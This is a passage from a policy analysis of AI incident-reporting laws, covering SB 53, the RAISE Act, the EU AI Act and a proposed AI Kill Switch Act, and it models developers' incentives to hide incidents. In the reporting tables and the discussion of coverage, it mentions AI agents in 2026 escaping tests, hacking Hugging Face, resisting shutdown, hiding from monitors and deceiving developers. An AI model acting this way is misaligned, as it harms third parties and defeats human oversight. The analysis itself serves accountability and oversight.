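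A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does not have to list every commitment it has altered, and Zhu found that companies' explanations often don't identify these changes. Requiring companies to publish a marked-up copy would show the changes and cost almost nothing.

Standard questions written in 2026 may cover the wrong dangers by 2028. Companies can also answer them falsely, as Z.ai could have done in the institute's survey. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials can enforce that ban only if somebody checks the answers.

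### What developers must report

Reporting laws differ most in which events they cover.

| Rule and status | Events covered | Deadline | Near-misses | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | $1 million per violation |
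| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | No | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, in force | Death or serious harm to health, property or rights; disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Resisting shutdown; hiding from monitors; loss of control; ten deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | No | $2 million a day |
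| Federal guidance of October 2026, voluntary | Significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's controls | None binding | Yes | None |

Illinois will use the same definition and deadline as New York. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition, so the shorter deadline may make little difference.

Similarly, Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nearly all of the 18 incidents they studied appear to fall outside California's SB 53, although they leave the final answer to a legal analysis. Most of the incidents injured nobody. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that California officials said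 the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called that gap a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is also uncertain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, since the attack caused none of the harms the Act lists. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but its guidance is not binding.

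The AI Kill Switch Act would cover more kinds of misbehaviour but exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Many of the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests. Because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, the exclusion arguably ends once an agent escapes, but the opposite reading is also possible.

Lawmakers have a good reason to exempt tests from incident reporting. Researchers provoke misbehaviour to learn about it, and a duty to report every instance would swamp regulators and penalise the most thorough testers. A narrower exemption could cover only behaviour that a test was meant to provoke and that affected nothing outside the test. GovAI wants the laws to include incidents in training, testing and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require reports only after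 a model's deployment, which would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026.

The federal guidance defines incidents most broadly. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and developers should also share near-misses. Hoefer argues that while an accident shows what failed once, a collection of near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing. Developers could then repair a weakness before it hurts anyone.

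An agent that makes thousands of attempts an hour can produce a huge number of near-misses, and companies will disagree about which risks were foreseeable. Developers could report the serious near-misses individually and give totals for the rest. Those totals should include the number of tests or hours of activity, so that a company doesn't look more dangerous just because it monitors more. Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for combining different kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. A sensible combination for AI would be compulsory reports of serious incidents and voluntary reports of near-misses.

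### Fines and the chance of discovery

A reporting duty changes a developer's decision only if breaking it is expensive. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer D in lost sales, lawsuits and embarrassment. If the developer hides the incident, somebody discovers it with probability p, and the developer then suffers D anyway plus a fine, F. Hiding pays when

D > p(D + F), which is the same as D > pF/(1 − p).

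With a 20% chance of discovery and a fine of $1 million, the right-hand side is $250,000. A developer that cares only about money will therefore hide any incident that would cost it more than $250,000 to disclose. For a frontier developer, losing one large customer could cost more than that.

The table shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Its last column uses $72 million, the average amount a $10 billion company loses in value after a disclosed cyberattack.

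| Chance of discovery | Largest disclosure cost at which a $1 million fine deters hiding | Fine needed if disclosure costs $72 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $53,000 | $1.37 billion |
| 20% | $250,000 | $288 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $72 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $8 million |

Raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 90% deters as much hiding as making the fine 36 times larger. A fine that works for a public accident may therefore be far too small for an incident that nobody outside the company sees.

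Fines that grow with a company's size, or with how long it fails to report an incident, deter concealment better than a fixed $1 million fine. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. At a 20% chance of discovery, that would deter the company from hiding incidents that would cost up to $375 million to disclose. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, failing to report for 180 days could bring a $360 million fine, which at the same chance of discovery would deter hiding incidents that would cost up to $90 million to disclose. Both estimates assume that officials impose the maximum fine.

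None of these fines applies to an incident that the law does not cover, so F is zero and the developer gains by hiding the incident whenever it has any chance of success. For the incidents of 2026, widening the definition in SB 53 would matter more than raising its fine.

The formula leaves out reputation and conscience. These may be why OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that the law probably did not require them to report. A company caught hiding something loses trust as well as paying the fine, so the full penalty is larger than the formula assumes.

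### Making discovery more likely

Regulators can find out more if developers keep better records. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible for it. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company knew about the attack for days before anyone established whose agents they were. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users and victims as well as companies, which would make it harder for a developer to keep an incident quiet.

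Incidents without an outside victim are likely to come out only if an employee reports them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about a catastrophic danger to the public or a violation of the law. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. It may not cover a contractor, or an engineer on another team who discovers a concealed incident.

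Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees respond to rewards as well as protection. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed about 41% of large American frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. SB 53 offers no reward, and an AI company employee who speaks out may give up shares worth far more than a salary.

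Whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets or raise false alarms, which are the usual objections to whistleblowing. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce both risks because officials can investigate before anything becomes public.

### What aviation protects

A government can also encourage disclosure by creating a safe harbour, which limits the penalties for someone who reports a problem promptly and honestly.

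In the earlier example, the developer faces a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of discovery. If disclosing its incident would cost $400,000, the developer stays silent, because hiding it costs an average of $280,000, or 20% of the combined $1.4 million. A safe harbour that saved an honest reporter more than $120,000 would reverse the decision, provided that a developer caught hiding an incident could not claim it.

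The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

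A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone. The FAA can still record that the person broke a rule.

The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a person is unfit for the job. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These limits stop people from using a report to escape punishment for recklessness.

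NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has sent out many warnings based on them. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to an organisation they trust, but much weaker evidence that the system prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and cockpit warning equipment improved over the same decades. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

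A pilot who confesses mainly fears losing a licence, but an AI developer also fears lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator cannot prevent. A separate FAA programme for companies is a closer model. It lets an airline avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. The AI Kill Switch Act would offer a weaker incentive, since it would only require officials to consider voluntary disclosure when they set a fine.

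GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. The evidence doesn't justify much more than a pilot, since nobody has tested whether safe harbours make AI developers more candid.

### Candour and the claims of victims

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. OpenAI had already published a technical report on the attack and allowed an outside investigation. Whether or not the state relies on those disclosures, other developers' lawyers may now advise against publishing so much.

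Full immunity would solve that problem but leave victims worse off, because a developer could report an incident just to stop anyone from using the facts against it. Brundage and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, and they say these must not leave a gap in liability.

Under American law, courts may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, but victims can still use the facts its investigators gathered. An AI law could make a similar compromise by protecting a developer's written analysis of what went wrong from use in lawsuits, while leaving its logs, messages and test results available to anyone it had harmed.

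This protection would persuade fewer companies to disclose than immunity would, because lawsuits would still make disclosure expensive. A regulator could vary the protection according to who was harmed. If an incident harmed nobody outside the company, the regulator could reasonably waive the whole fine for a prompt report, because no victim would lose a claim and outsiders would be unlikely to discover the incident otherwise. If a developer's agent broke into another organisation's systems, that organisation's right to compensation should come first. The organisation may also discover the break-in itself, so the public gains less from rewarding the developer for reporting it.

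### Telling the regulator in confidence

Confidential reporting keeps details from rivals, attackers and the press, so developers risk less by disclosing, and it takes nothing from victims. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the AI Kill Switch Act would do the same for reports to the federal government.

A regulator that receives confidential reports may fail to act on what it learns. The federal road safety regulator twice considered investigating General Motors' cars but decided against it both times, and the public could not object because it had not heard about the decisions. Confidential reports also deprive customers of the feedback that made people in the laboratory experiments more suspicious of silence.

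Publishing incident totals would help. From 2027, California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents developers report. The summary may contain little if very few incidents meet the legal definition. Ziosi and co-authors say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

GovAI proposes adding independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near-misses, followed by checks that the developer has made its repairs. Neither the US states nor the EU requires such investigations. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's consent, and GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations were too limited in scope to answer important questions.

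### Duties to test and strict liability

As Polinsky and Shavell showed, a duty to disclose can discourage testing unless the law requires the tests too. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models both to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and to report serious incidents. In the United States, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, includes independent evaluation and reporting in its full title, but it had not become law by the end of November.

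Such duties suit shutdown drills better than tests for deception, because officials can easily describe a successful drill.

Current American law is far from strict liability, under which even a careful developer would pay for the harm its agents cause. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, so companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break in unprompted. California argues that OpenAI was at fault because it should have foreseen the attack, but under strict liability the state would not need to show fault.

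Strict liability gives a developer more reason to prevent incidents but also more reason to hide them, because each one it admits adds to the damages it owes. Extra damages for concealment can offset the incentive to hide. If a developer that hides an incident must pay triple damages when caught, hiding costs more on average than disclosing whenever the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

### The remedies in order of evidence

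The ranking below reflects how well real behaviour supports each remedy, not how much good it would do if it worked.

| Rank | Remedy | Failure it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard disclosures, placed where investors and large customers will see them | Ambiguous silence | US mines and salad dressing |
| 2 | Independent measurement, including audited drills | Controls that outsiders cannot judge | Cigarette filters in the 1950s |
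| 3 | Reporting duties with substantial fines | Concealed incidents | Cyberattacks under different state laws |
| 4 | Whistleblower protection and rewards | A low chance of discovery | Corporate fraud cases |
| 5 | Safe harbours and confidential reports | The cost of candour | Aviation reports |
| 6 | A uniform duty to have shutdown controls | Controls that look like a sign of danger, or mainly protect outsiders | Economic models and a few historical cases |
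| 7 | Duties to test, and strict liability | Deliberate ignorance and harm to outsiders | Economic models |

Standard disclosure comes first because the evidence for it is more rigorous than the evidence for independent measurement. Researchers could compare companies or products before and after a law changed. The best evidence for independent measurement is how one industry, cigarette makers, responded to published tar figures.

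Reporting duties rank third because the evidence is thin. Companies kept a smaller share of cyberattacks undisclosed in states with stricter rules, but those states may have differed in other ways.

The duty to have shutdown controls ranks low because there is little sign that developers leave them out for fear of alarming customers. If the obstacle is instead cost or indifference to harm to others, a legal duty would still lead developers to build more controls. It would need drills and fines to make sure the controls work, because a developer that did not want a control would have an incentive to spend as little on it as possible.

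Better evidence on reporting may come in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Comparing the states will reveal little, because the same few developers will be subject to both laws and to California's. Researchers could instead compare what those developers report before and after the new laws take effect, but they will learn much less if the legal definitions still exclude most incidents.
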